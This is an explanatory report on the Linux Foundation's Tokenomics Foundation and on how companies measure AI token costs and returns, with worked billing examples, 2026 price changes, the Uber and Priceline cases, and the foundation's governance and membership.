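# The Tokenomics Foundation and how companies measure returns on AI spending

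## Tokens, AI bills and why companies struggle to judge them

On August 4, 2026, the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit behind Linux and many other open-source projects, launched the Tokenomics Foundation, a membership body that will write open standards for measuring what AI costs companies and what they get back (Linux Foundation, 2026). A finance chief needs to know both to work out the return on the company's AI spending.

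"Tokenomics" here means the economics of producing, using and selling AI output. The word has an older, unrelated meaning in cryptocurrency, where it refers to the supply rules of digital coins. In *Token Economics* (2026), J.R. Storment, the new foundation's executive director, describes the field as FinOps applied to AI. FinOps is the practice of tracking, assigning and controlling technology spending that varies with use. Companies first developed it for cloud computing, where the bill also depends on what engineers ran that month.

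### What the meter counts

A token is a small piece of text or other data that a model reads or writes, and most AI services charge by the token. Storment estimates that 1,500 English words are roughly 2,048 tokens, so a 500-word page is about 680. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimates that a token is about four characters long.

These are averages, because each supplier splits text in its own way and can change how it does so. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it kept the previous version's standard list price but changed how the model splits text. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) ran the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through both versions. The English text rose from 2,356 tokens to 3,341, an increase of 42%, while the Mandarin text hardly changed. A company that sent the same English documents to both models at the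 standard price would have paid more for the new one to read them.

A call is one request to a model, together with the answer. Suppliers sort its tokens into kinds and price them differently:

- Input tokens are everything the model reads: the question, the standing instructions, any documents the software attaches, and the conversation so far.
- Cached tokens are input that the supplier has kept from an earlier call, typically the standing instructions or a long document. Reading them again takes less computing, and the supplier charges less. For its GPT-5.6 models OpenAI takes 90% off the input price for cached reads, but adds 25% when a customer first stores the text.
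- Output tokens are everything the model writes.
- Reasoning tokens are the working that many models write out before they answer. Suppliers generally bill them as output, even where the user never sees them.

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, calling models and tools repeatedly. A chatbot answers a question in one call, while an agent might read the question, look up the account, check a policy, draft a reply and test the draft. Each step takes at least one call, and most of those calls include the earlier steps as input.

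### One bill, worked through

The cost of a single call is simple to calculate. OpenAI's formula multiplies the number of input tokens, cached input tokens and output tokens each by its own rate per million, then adds the results. The prices below are invented but realistic.

| Kind of token | Tokens in the call | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 5,000 | $3.00 | $0.0150 |
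| Cached input | 15,000 | $0.30 | $0.0045 |
| Output | 1,000 | $15.00 | $0.0150 |
| Whole call | 21,000 | | $0.0345 |

Suppose that an agent on a company's support desk needs eight such calls to deal with one customer's ticket. The ticket costs $0.276, and 100,000 tickets a month cost $27,600. (Real calls differ in size, and an agent's later calls tend to be longer than its first.)

Output makes up less than 5% of the tokens in this example but 43% of the cost, which is one reason a raw token count is a poor guide to the bill. Small technical details matter just as much. If the cache fails and the company pays the full input price for all 20,000 tokens, each call costs $0.075 and the monthly bill is $60,000. If the cache works but someone switches on a reasoning mode that adds 3,000 tokens to every call, the monthly bill is $63,600. The number of customers, tickets and employees is the same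 in all three cases. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the founder of a US infrastructure company of about 700 people recalled an employee running up around $10,000 in a week through a caching mistake.

Total cost of ownership is everything an AI system costs, including computing, storage, software and staff as well as tokens, so the $27,600 is only part of what the support desk's agent costs to run. Return on investment, or ROI, is the gain from spending minus its cost, divided by its cost. If the $27,600 were the whole cost and saved the company $40,000 in other expenses, the ROI would be $12,400 divided by $27,600, or 45%. The supplier's invoice shows part of the cost, but the company has to work out the savings itself.

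### Why bills rose while prices fell

Spending is price times volume, and for most of the period since 2023 volume has grown faster than price has fallen. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, summarises a brief from the consultancy Bain & Company, which reported that token costs halved between December 2024 and 2025 while the number of tokens consumed grew by 450%. At half the price and 5.5 times the volume, spending would be 2.75 times as high. Rogelberg also cites an index from the data company Silicon Data, which shows that the price of a token has fallen more than 90% since 2023 while spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that coal use had risen as steam engines became more efficient.

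Storment says the number of tokens a single request uses depends on the standing instructions sent with every call, the documents and history attached to it, the choice of model, the length of the answer, and retries and checks. These factors multiply one another. Storment estimates that a question that passes through a document search, a reasoning model and three tool calls may use ten to a hundred times as many tokens as a direct question to a smaller model.

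Suppliers' data also show token use rising. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reported that reasoning tokens per customer organisation grew about 320-fold, partly because reasoning models were new and use started near zero. Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams, measured an 18.6-fold rise in tokens per developer over nine months.

The best-known summary of all this is The Next Web's headline, *Token prices fell 98%. Enterprise AI bills tripled*. Both claims are weaker than they look.

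The Next Web compares a price of $20 per million tokens in late 2022 with about $0.40 now, for performance equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-4. But OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023. *Enterprise AI cost intelligence*, an analysis that tries to trace the claim, suggests that the $20 may be a simplified price for a later version of GPT-4. It also quotes a closer match from Stanford University's AI Index, where the price of performance at the level of GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. On either reading, the 98% fall is in the price of a fixed and by now modest level of ability. Few companies kept using models at that level, so few saw their average price fall nearly as much.

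The claim that AI bills tripled has no traceable source. The Next Web credits a rise of 320% to "multiple industry analyses" but names none of them, and a 320% rise would be more than a quadrupling. The number may come from Storment's essay of a few weeks earlier, though nobody has confirmed this. The essay says that total enterprise spending on generative AI grew 3.2-fold in a year, to $37 billion in 2025. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* attributes that total to Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, and describes it as an estimate for the United States. The paper also shows that four widely cited totals for 2025 differ by a factor of about 40, depending on what each one counts. Even a perfect market total would not show what happened to a typical company's bill, because the total also grows when new customers arrive. Bain's figures are better support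 for a near-tripling, though Rogelberg does not say which companies they cover.

Another common figure is that an agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. This one can be traced to a Gartner press release from March 2026, which does not specify the tasks or models compared. The range is best treated as an informed estimate. Because it counts tokens rather than money, the effect on a bill depends on which kinds of token the agent uses. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that the computing cost of one agentic workflow would rise more than fivefold through 2028, as companies give agents harder work and choose stronger models for it.

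The Linux Foundation's announcement relies on a forecast that token consumption will grow 24-fold by 2030, from Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026). The bank's analysts simulated some common uses of agents, such as booking travel and handling a call to a support centre, and counted the tokens. They then projected adoption by consumers and businesses together, which gave a total of 120 quadrillion tokens a month in 2030. The forecast covers only volume, but Goldman Sachs also reports that the cost of producing a token is falling by 60% to 70% a year. If even the lower rate held for four years, 24 times the tokens would cost about 40% less to produce than today's volume does. Customers might not see any of that saving. Goldman Sachs tells investors that costs are falling faster than prices, which will widen the margins of the large cloud companies.

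Forecasters also disagree about current token volume, so their estimates offer a company little help with next year's budget. Goldman Sachs' numbers imply about 5 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026. Gartner's estimate, which CIO Dive reported in August, is 300 trillion a day, or about 9 quadrillion a month, with growth of 500% to 600% a year. At that rate, global volume would pass Goldman Sachs' 2030 figure in about a year and a half.

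### Prices and cost per task in the second half of 2026

At the August launch, Storment said that per-token costs had levelled off after 2025 and that new models were arriving at higher prices (Estrada, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase, Accenture and others are teaming up on a new venture*). The Linux Foundation (2026) had used nearly the same words in its June announcement, and they were fair then. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, double the price of its previous best model. The Decoder noted that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks also doubled, from $4,970 to $9,940, for a score 5.7% higher.

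The claim was soon out of date. On July 30 OpenAI cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens to $0.20 and $1.20. On August 21 it lowered the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to $4 and $20, a promotional price set to last at least three months, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). More cuts followed in the autumn. The table compares Willison's records from early summer and November, in dollars per million tokens, with input prices first and output prices second.

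| Product line | June or July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's top model | Claude Fable 5: 10 / 50 | Claude Fable 5.2: 8 / 40 |
| OpenAI's top model | GPT-5.6 Sol: 5 / 30 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 8 / 40 |
| OpenAI's Sol line | GPT-5.6 Sol: 5 / 30 | GPT-6.2 Sol: 2 / 10 |
| OpenAI's cheapest model | GPT-5.6 Luna: 1 / 6 | GPT-6 Luna: 0.10 / 0.50 |
| Anthropic's cheapest model | Claude Haiku 4.5: 1 / 5 | Claude Haiku 5.5: 0.10 / 0.50 |

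The second and third rows start from the same model. In June Sol was OpenAI's flagship. By November OpenAI was selling Sol for everyday work and had put a more expensive model, Astra, above it. The output price fell by two thirds for customers that stayed with the Sol name and rose by a third for those that always used OpenAI's best model. The two groups could therefore accurately report opposite trends in OpenAI's prices.

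List prices can also depend on prompt length or change on a set date. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. Google sold two of its new Gemini 4 models at $2 and $10 until November 30 and set the price to double the next day, so a company that based its 2027 budget on its November invoices would have used half the new price for those models.

None of this gives the price of a piece of work, so in June the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing a cost per task. It divides the cost of running a model through its whole set of benchmarks by the number of tasks. Cost per task can rise even when list prices fall. In September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same input and output prices as Fable 5 and a 75% cut in the price of cached reads. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that a task cost $3.76 on the new model at its highest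 setting, against $3.14 on the old one. Cheaper cached reads saved about $1.40 a task, but the model wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens, and the extra tokens cost more than the cache saved. The new model also scored four points higher, so the 20% increase in cost came with some improvement in performance.

Other releases lowered the cost per task. Claude Opus 5 cost 20% less per task than Fable 5 on one set of office tasks, The Decoder reported, and Artificial Analysis measured a drop of about 17% between two Gemini 4 models in November. Among small models, Meta's Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same list price for short prompts and scored almost the same on the Artificial Analysis index when both ran at their second-highest or highest reasoning settings, yet the average task cost about $0.12 on one and $0.25 on the other. The newsletter mimetiq describes a study by researchers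 at Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon in which the model with the lower list price cost more in practice in nearly a third of comparisons.

On this evidence, list prices fell in the second half of 2026, steeply for the cheapest models and by about a fifth at the top of Anthropic's range, while cost per task rose in some cases and fell in others. Benchmark tasks at least stay fixed, so their costs can be compared over time, but a company's own tasks change from month to month and tend to grow as the models get better.

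### Uber and Priceline

The ride-hailing company Uber became the standard example of a company misjudging its AI budget. In April 2026 its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already". Engineers' use of AI coding tools, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code, had used up the full year's AI budget within a few months. Uber had encouraged this use and even ranked engineers on internal leaderboards by how much AI they consumed, a practice people in the industry call tokenmaxxing. Later accounts have described the budget as a narrower "coding budget" or a broader "IT budget", but Neppalli Naga was referring to the AI budget. Neither Rogelberg nor the later Axios report gives its size.

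Willison attributes much of the overrun to timing, because Uber would have set the figure in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become. Such an overrun reflects poor forecasting and does not show whether Uber wasted the money. In May, Andrew Macdonald, the company's president and chief operating officer, said in a podcast interview that he could not connect the usage figures to useful new features for customers: "That link is not there yet." According to The Information, he said the costs become harder to justify without a direct link.

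Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, according to a Bloomberg report that Willison quotes. Willison calculates that an engineer using two tools could spend at most $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for an Uber software engineer in the United States.

Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports that by late August Uber's weekly agent requests had grown 9.4 times since February, while its total AI spending had been stable since April. With the model held constant, the cost per 1,000 requests was down nearly 34% from its April peak. Uber achieved this through ordinary engineering. Software now sends each task to a suitable model, using cheaper ones for small tasks. Uber capped interactive sessions at 400,000 tokens, even where the model could take a million, and engineers see the running cost of a session as they work.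 Uber also extended the life of its cache from five minutes to an hour, because people often left sessions idle for more than five minutes and the company then paid full price for the model to reread everything.

These are Uber's own figures, and the two main numbers have different starting points. Some of the 9.4-fold growth may have come between February and April, when spending was still rising. Neppalli Naga also said that the savings did not come from restricting access, which is hard to reconcile with the $1,500 cap unless few people reached it. Still, the case is decent evidence that agents don't have to make bills rise sharply. Uber held its spending flat through a period of heavy growth, mostly by attending to things it had earlier ignored. Its disclosures since May cover costs, not the gap in benefits that Macdonald described that month.

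*The token bill comes due* (Bellan, 2026) reports that a routine renewal of Priceline's contract for Cursor, an AI coding tool, came back four to five times as expensive, according to an employee of the travel-booking company who spoke to TechCrunch. It is not public how much of the increase came from heavier use and how much from new terms. The Next Web reports that Priceline has begun to set token limits for some groups, and that its senior director of IT finance, Chris Reed, already sees discrepancies between the usage that suppliers report and Priceline's internal data. If the two counts disagree, the buyer and supplier can dispute the volume used to calculate the bill as well as the price.

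Reed endorsed the Tokenomics Foundation in the Linux Foundation's June announcement, which gives him the same job title at Booking.com, Priceline's sister company, so he is not a neutral witness. That does not make his account wrong, but much of the public testimony about runaway AI bills comes from people who have joined the effort to standardise them or who sell tools to control them.

### From flat rates to the meter

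Until 2026 many companies bought AI the way they bought other software, at a fixed price per employee, or seat. The supplier carried the risk of heavy use. This arrangement was fragile, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), because two employees with the same licence may use radically different amounts of computing. Agents widened the gap because they can keep working while the employee does something else. Willison estimated that his own usage would cost about $1,000 a month at list prices with each of Anthropic and OpenAI, but he paid each company $100 a month on individual plans.

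Anthropic changed its terms for large customers in April 2026. According to Storment, it replaced bundles that included a token allowance with a seat fee that covers no usage, plus a quantity of tokens that the customer commits to in advance. It also stopped customers from running other companies' agent software on its flat-rate individual plans. Analysts had estimated that such software used about five times as much computing as the subscription price could support.

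According to the newsletter Growth Unhinged, this affected the software company Pylon because it was about to pass 150 seats, not because its use of AI had surged. Pylon says Anthropic requires customers to move to the Enterprise tier at that point, where they pay the standard rate for every token.

Metered pricing has moved the risk of rising usage from the supplier to the buyer. In an invented example, a company has 200 employees who each use $150 worth of tokens a month at list prices. It pays $20,000 a month on a flat plan at $100 a seat, or $34,000 on a metered plan that charges list price for tokens plus a $20 seat fee. Usage then triples because the employees start running agents. The flat bill stays at $20,000, although the supplier is now delivering $90,000 worth of tokens, while the metered bill rises to $94,000.

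Committing in advance also exposes a buyer to forecasting errors. A buyer that forecasts too little usage has to find more money mid-year, as Uber did, and one that forecasts too much has promised to pay for tokens it may not need. Storment compares the arrangement to reserving capacity with a cloud provider. But cloud customers had years of usage records to forecast from, and few companies have even two years of records for agents.

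GitHub, which is part of Microsoft, made a similar change in the same month. It tightened the limits on individual plans for its coding assistant Copilot and began to count tokens, saying that long agent sessions consumed far more than the plans had allowed for. Individuals and small teams can still buy flat-rate plans, and in October Anthropic and OpenAI both made some of these more generous by adding credits for metered use. The move away from flat rates affected large buyers, which is why it shows up in corporate budgets.

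Metered pricing at least lets a customer see what it consumes. Storment told Estrada that seat licences, credits and "unlimited" bundles separate usage from cost, and that a company cannot assign costs it cannot measure. Seeing who consumed the tokens, and for what, takes more work. In SiliconANGLE's *Tokenomics tracking rules for enterprise AI architectures* (2026), Storment describes companies with a giant bill from an AI provider that cannot say "who's responsible and what are they using it for". Nishant Gupta, chief availability officer at the software company Salesforce, adds in the same interview that tokens are hard to relate to any business outcome, and that even the relation between input and output is hard to predict. The invented support desk uses 16.8 billion tokens across 800,000 calls in a month, but those totals don't distinguish a ticket that the agent solved from one that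 it passed to a colleague after eight useless calls.

Some companies have decided not to worry about their token bills. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which interviewed large enterprises about the reported cutbacks, estimates that the heaviest users bring in most of the AI suppliers' revenue and are unlikely to spend less this year. The founder who told The Pragmatic Engineer about the $10,000 week treats tokens as part of the cost of an engineer. At $2,000 a month, they come to $24,000 a year, compared with cash pay of $200,000 to $400,000, so they pay for themselves if an engineer produces 6% to 12% more value. That is a small gain, and many engineering teams may well achieve it, but a company can't tell without some measure of what its engineers produce.

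## Who runs the Tokenomics Foundation and how it makes standards

The Tokenomics Foundation wants companies to work out together how to measure what their AI spending produces, instead of each doing it alone. A company that invents its own measure can't compare its results with anyone else's, and it has to persuade its suppliers by itself to provide the data. Storment, who was running the FinOps Foundation when the plan became public, calls the work "pre-competitive", meaning that every company needs it and none expects to gain an edge from it.

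The foundation's main dates so far, and those it has announced, are:

- June 3, 2026: The Linux Foundation announced that it intended to create the new body and named 12 supporters.
- July 30: The Governing Board met for the first time.
- August 4: The Linux Foundation launched the Tokenomics Foundation with what it called 30 initial members.
- September 22 and 23: The foundation's first conference, Tokenomicon, took place in Amsterdam alongside a FinOps event. The foundation published a survey of companies on the second day.
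- February 8–9 and June 7–10, 2027: The next conferences are due in London and San Diego.
- 2027, with no month given: Storment expects formal specifications.

On launch day Storment told Estrada that the Technical Steering Committee, which is supposed to guide the foundation's technical work, was still forming. The foundation had already published its first framework, Big-T, a method for classifying workloads by their token use. The committee therefore had no chance to review Big-T before it was published.

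### Board, committee and working groups

The Governing Board helps set the foundation's direction and decides how to spend its money. In June the Linux Foundation planned for a single Technical Committee to develop the specifications, benchmarks and frameworks. By August it had divided that job between a Technical Steering Committee, which agrees on which problems matter most, and working groups of members, which write the material.

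This gives a good deal of influence to the people who take part. A working group can spend hours debating what counts as a cached token, and a software company whose product depends on the answer will spare staff for that more readily than a bank will.

The Linux Foundation describes the working groups as "IP-managed" but doesn't give the terms. In standards work, this usually means that participants agree in advance how others may use their contributions, including any patents. Without such an agreement, a company could help write its own patented method into a standard and later charge everyone who follows it.

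The foundation's website describes it as a series of LF Projects, LLC, a company that houses Linux Foundation projects. The FinOps Foundation's technical project has the same legal form, and the Linux Foundation's *Directed Fund Participation Agreement* shows that a separate fund raises and spends its money. The fund's Governing Board can amend the fund's charter only with the Linux Foundation's approval. If the Tokenomics Foundation copies this arrangement, its board will control the budget, and the Linux Foundation will be able to veto changes to the charter.

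The FinOps Foundation also partly separates funding from technical decisions. According to its *Technical Advisory Council* page, the council that oversees its technical work has 15 members, and the Governing Board picks three of them. The Linux Foundation gave no such numbers for the Tokenomics Foundation in either of its announcements.

Storment described how the foundation plans to develop specifications in IT Brew's *A new industry group wants to standardize the value of AI*. First, large buyers of AI compare their problems. The foundation then collects their differing views and publishes guidance, which it can do quickly. In the medium term, it wants to define metrics that let a company compare itself with its peers. In 2027, it hopes to turn some of this work into specifications that model providers and data centres could follow when they report usage and cost.

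Guidance is advice that a company's own staff can adapt as they like, while a specification has to define details, such as the name and meaning of every column in a data file, precisely enough for software to check whether a supplier has complied. The model for such specifications is FOCUS, the open format for billing data, which has its own steering committee. The Linux Foundation announced that the committee ratified version 1.4 on June 4. Nobody has said publicly which body will ratify the Tokenomics Foundation's specifications, or by what majority.

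Companies will not be required to follow the foundation's specifications, even after they are ratified. Storment told IT Brew that the foundation hopes its specifications will "over time move toward standards" as more companies adopt them. Large customers would agree on what data they want and then press their suppliers for it, as he says they did with cloud providers. The plan is plausible because a bank that spends heavily on AI has some leverage over its suppliers, and a group of such customers has more. But a supplier with more demand than it can serve has little reason to provide the data.

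Competition law also constrains the foundation, because rival companies that meet to discuss prices risk breaking it. Storment says the Linux Foundation provides "a clean antitrust environment" where competitors, customers and government agencies can agree on basic definitions. Agreeing on what a reasoning token is should raise little legal concern, but the planned benchmarks will need more care if members share what they pay.

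Companies can use the foundation's published work without joining. In June it released its website under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the material, even commercially, if they give credit. If the foundation keeps that licence, members are paying mainly for a say in what the standards contain.

### Who joined and who did not

Only seven companies are on both the June list of supporters and the August list of members: Accenture, Flexera, IBM, JPMorganChase, Oracle, SAP and ServiceNow. Booking.com, Google Cloud, KPMG, Microsoft and Salesforce are only on the June list. The August list has 22 new names.

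The absence of Google Cloud and Microsoft is the most important change. Both run very large cloud services that sell access to AI models, so a token standard would need them to change their bills. The Linux Foundation gave no reason for their absence, which doesn't necessarily mean they withdrew. The organisations on the June list had "expressed initial support", a much smaller commitment than membership, and a large company's lawyers can easily take more than two months to approve an agreement.

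The Linux Foundation says the Tokenomics Foundation has 30 members but names only 29. Press coverage mentions four other companies that could be the thirtieth. Estrada includes Booking.com and KPMG among the founding supporters. The Stack, a technology news site, names Equifax as a member and says Salesforce's Nishant Gupta is on the board. If all four companies had joined, the total would be 33.

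Salesforce is perhaps the most likely of the four, because a company with a board seat would normally be a member. But the evidence for the seat is weak. The August release quotes Gupta in support of the foundation, but it repeats word for word the quotation that the Linux Foundation used in June, so it isn't evidence of what Salesforce did in between. The "30" may also have been a round number, as Estrada writes "about 30".

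All these lists date from the launch. The foundation has a members page on its website and still invites companies to join, so its membership may have changed since.

No company known mainly for building frontier models, the most capable models available, is on either list. In June the Linux Foundation said in its headline material that the new body "brings together" frontier model providers. The closest among the 12 supporters was Google Cloud, whose parent company makes the Gemini models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, were missing in both June and August.

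Storment told IT Brew that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to the Linux Foundation and that he is coordinating with them, partly through the Agentic AI Foundation, a sister body that works on the software connecting agents to other systems. He expects them to join the Tokenomics Foundation, as suppliers generally did in his earlier programmes. He also said he had recently been hearing much more interest in providers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

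Membership of the Linux Foundation is weak evidence that a company supports the Tokenomics Foundation, since the company may have joined because it cares about Linux or cloud software and have no wish to standardise its AI bills. The labs' absence doesn't stop the Tokenomics Foundation from teaching finance teams to classify workloads, but the foundation can't produce detailed usage data that OpenAI hasn't released. A lab could publish such data without joining, or join without changing its bills, so changes to the labs' invoices will be a better sign of progress than membership.

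### Whose interests the standards serve

The table groups the 29 named members by their main role in the market for AI and its management. The grouping is rough because large companies play several roles and every member presumably buys some AI.

| Main role | Members named in August | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in tracking or cutting technology costs or emissions | Calero, Cast AI, DoiT, Finout, Flexera, Greenpixie, Kion, North Cloud, Pay-i, PointFive, Revenium, Stacklet, Vantage, XOsphere, Yarken | 15 |
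| Large suppliers of software, computing or hardware | Broadcom, Hitachi, IBM, Lenovo, Nebius, Oracle, SAP, ServiceNow | 8 |
| Consultants and resellers | Accenture, SHI, WWT | 3 |
| Mainly buyers | BNY, GoDaddy, JPMorganChase | 3 |

About half the members are specialists that sell ways to manage AI spending, the problem the foundation exists to solve. IBM and Broadcom also sell such products. IBM owns Apptio, which makes cost-management software, and Broadcom promoted a product called ValueOps AI Tokenomics in its statement in the Linux Foundation's press release. Only three members are mainly customers.

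Some members have been quick to use the connection in their marketing. Yarken issued a press release headlined "Yarken and Linux Foundation join forces to challenge hidden AI token costs", in which it called itself the platform "leading the charge". Storment appears with an IBM executive in Apptio's webinar *The State of Tokenomics*, which viewers must fill in a form to watch. Apptio advertises the webinar with the claim that tokens are only about 25% of AI spending. That may be right, but Apptio benefits from the claim because it sells software to track the other 75%.

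None of this is improper, since standards bodies need people who understand the subject and many of those people work for vendors. But vendors may shape the standards to suit their products. A company that sells agents, for example, would benefit from a value measure that credits the agent with every task no person touched. The foundation plans to start its work on value with a similar measure, the share of work completed without human involvement.

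Estrada asked Storment how he would stop the framework from favouring suppliers. Storment replied that the Linux Foundation has a long record of bringing competitors together on neutral ground, that the new body looks first at the needs of companies that use AI, and that it takes input from a community of more than 120,000 people. He said the body's output will always be "vendor-agnostic".

Storment's answer describes good intentions and a decent track record but no rules, such as seats reserved for buyers, a cap on votes from any one kind of company, or a way for customers to block a draft they dislike. The 120,000 people are the community around all the Linux Foundation's work on technology spending, and most presumably came for FinOps. They can comment on drafts, but nobody has said they can vote.

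Public statements link four companies to the Governing Board. The Stack names Gupta and Arvind Joshi, who is chief operating officer and chief financial officer of JPMorganChase's technology division. DoiT and SHI mentioned their own seats in launch statements. Of the four, only JPMorganChase is mainly a buyer. These four may well understate buyers' share of the board, because a company that sells to businesses has more reason to advertise a board seat than a bank does.

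The Agentic AI Foundation shows how the Linux Foundation can tie influence to fees. Silver membership costs $10,000 and gives access to general meetings and working groups. Gold membership costs $200,000 and lets a company nominate someone for election to a shared board seat. Platinum, the tier above Gold, gives full voting rights on key decisions. If the Tokenomics Foundation has similar tiers, the small cost-management firms that dominate the list by number may have little formal power, and the balance on the board will depend on which large companies pay for the top tier. Large banks and large sellers of AI could both afford it.

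The members' disagreements with one another are a better argument for neutrality than the one Storment gave Estrada. Fifteen specialists in related businesses are unlikely to let one member write its own product into a standard. Cast AI's co-founder Laurent Gil even used his launch statement to criticise the wider effort, saying that "the industry is standardizing the meter in the middle and ignoring both ends". By "ends" he meant the cost of producing a token and the business result it leads to. Gil says his company's research found that businesses use only 5% of the capacity of their graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. Cast AI sells software to raise that figure, while members such as Nebius and Oracle rent out computing capacity and may be less eager to publicise how much of it sits idle.

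This rivalry protects against favouritism towards one vendor, but less against assumptions that nearly all the vendors share, such as the idea that AI costs are complicated enough to need specialist tools. A company deciding whether to adopt one of the foundation's methods could ask whether its own staff can apply it with a spreadsheet and the supplier's data, because who sat on the committee matters much less if they can.

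### How tokenomics differs from FinOps

The Linux Foundation already had a body for managing variable technology spending, the FinOps Foundation, so it had to explain why AI needed another. Its people changed their account of how FinOps and tokenomics relate between May and August. In May, Storment defined token economics as the discipline of metering an organisation's AI use, attributing it and tying it to business results, which closely resembles what FinOps does for cloud spending. In June, the Tokenomics Foundation (2026) divided its subject into the production, consumption and monetisation of tokens and described the consumption part as "FinOps for AI", which makes the part of FinOps that deals with AI a part of tokenomics. In August, Fuller (2026) argued in *FinOps and Tokenomics*, an article for the FinOps Foundation, that neither field contains the other.

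Fuller's case rests on differences in what FinOps and tokenomics cover in detail. FinOps practitioners treat everything that goes into producing AI output as a single line item, the amount the supplier charged. They then work out which team ran up the charge, how it compares with the forecast and who should act on it. Tokenomics covers the whole chain, from energy and chips through the choice of model to the price of the finished product, but includes little about who in the company owns each decision.

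When a FinOps team finds an unexpected cost, it asks whether caching would help and whether the job really needs the larger model. According to Fuller, the people working on tokenomics answer by designing the cache, testing whether quality holds up with fewer tokens, and working out whether the job can pay for itself at a cost the company can achieve. They also help price whatever the company sells as a result.

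His main example is a rise in the price of AI, for which FinOps and tokenomics produce different but correct reports. The FinOps report shows that the bill is well over forecast, traces the increase to a few workloads and calls for action. The tokenomics report shows that the company has been using steadily fewer tokens for each result, but that prices have risen faster than efficiency has improved.

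For example, the invented support desk from the previous section handles 100,000 tickets a month and spends $27,600 on tokens. If engineers cut the tokens needed for each ticket by 20%, keeping the same mix of token types, while the supplier raises all its prices by 50%, the new bill would be $27,600 × 0.8 × 1.5, or $33,120.

The FinOps report shows an overspend of $5,520, or 20%. The tokenomics report shows that the engineers' work saved the company $8,280 a month, because the bill would otherwise have been $41,400. A manager who sees only the FinOps report might freeze a project that is going well. If the company has only the tokenomics report, it has what Fuller calls a technically excellent programme that nobody has funded and no team is accountable for.

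Companies faced the opposite situation for much of the second half of 2026, when list prices were falling. Suppose the supplier halves its prices, but the support desk's agent starts wasting tokens and uses 60% more per ticket. The bill falls to $22,080, when it would have been $13,800 if token use had stayed the same. Because $22,080 is still 20% under forecast, a finance team that looks only at the total has no reason to investigate. This may be more dangerous than an overspend, which somebody would at least notice.

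The example is a good argument for tracking price and quantity separately, but a weaker one for having two disciplines. Accountants have long split cost changes into price and volume effects, and one analyst with both sets of numbers could write both reports. Fuller's argument about skills is stronger, because testing whether a cheaper model gives good enough answers takes engineering work that most finance teams can't do.

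Storment gave Estrada a more practical explanation, saying that the AI supply chain is broader and deeper than what FinOps covers, and that its technical problems need dedicated investment and their own governing strategy. When IT Brew asked whether companies will have tokenomics roles in the long term, he answered, "I really don't know". Some companies have appointed dedicated people, while others leave the work to the FinOps team, the engineers or the chief AI officer. In the survey in the Tokenomics Foundation's *State of Tokenomics, September 2026* (2026), 35% of respondents said a technology function owns AI economics, and 26% said several functions share it.

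The Tokenomics Foundation and the FinOps Foundation have separate governance but share events and staff resources. The FinOps Foundation has a single sign-up page for people interested in FinOps, tokenomics, FOCUS or IT asset management. The Tokenomics Foundation also helps pay for FOCUS, whose own committee decides what goes into it. At a company that already has a FinOps team, the split probably changes little about who manages AI costs. Its main effect is to give the foundations' work on AI costs a separate budget and board.

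### Promised and published work

The Linux Foundation published a roadmap at the launch. The table compares it with what the foundation had publicly announced by early December.

| Promised in August | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Big-T, for classifying workloads | First paper published by the launch |
| A basic course and certification | Available as AI Tokenomics Fundamentals |
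| Definitions of tokenomics and of token value | A web page on what tokenomics is; no agreed definition of token value |
| A reference model for the full cost of AI | No finished version |
| A standard method for cost per call | No finished version |
| Frameworks for measuring value and return | No finished version |
| Token cost data in FOCUS | Planned for version 1.5 and later |

The foundation has also produced work that was not on this list, mainly the September survey. It labels the survey "Release Candidate 1.0", a term software developers use for a version they expect to release unless someone finds a fault. Storment told IT Brew that the foundation was starting to publish descriptions of the people a company needs to involve, and that it had a five-layer approach to reducing AI costs.

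At the launch he was more ambitious, telling Estrada to expect new frameworks and definitions of value metrics almost every month until the end of 2026. That would mean about four by early December. The survey and the certification are substantial, but neither is a framework or a metric, so on the public record the foundation is behind that pace. More frameworks probably exist in unfinished form, since he said in August that several projects were in draft for the Amsterdam conference.

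The Linux Foundation had described the certification course as a way for people to apply the other items on its roadmap, including the full-cost model, the cost per call and the measure of value. The certification is now available to practitioners, although those methods are unfinished. A basic course can still usefully explain how token pricing works and why a cache matters, but the certificate isn't proof to an employer that someone has learned an agreed way to calculate the return on AI, because the foundation has yet to publish one.

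A delay of some months would be normal for a standards body, whose members have to agree before it can publish anything. But Storment says that AI services and their pricing change about ten times as often as cloud services did. Of the planned work, a definition of a cached token should still make sense after the next round of price cuts, but a benchmark for what companies pay could be out of date before a working group has finished checking it.

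## Counting the full cost of AI, per call and not per token

The foundation's roadmap includes two unfinished items on AI costs. One is a reference model that would name every component of an AI system's cost. The other is a standard method for calculating the cost to serve, or the full cost of running an AI service. The Linux Foundation wants companies to state that cost per call, "so the number maps to work actually performed".

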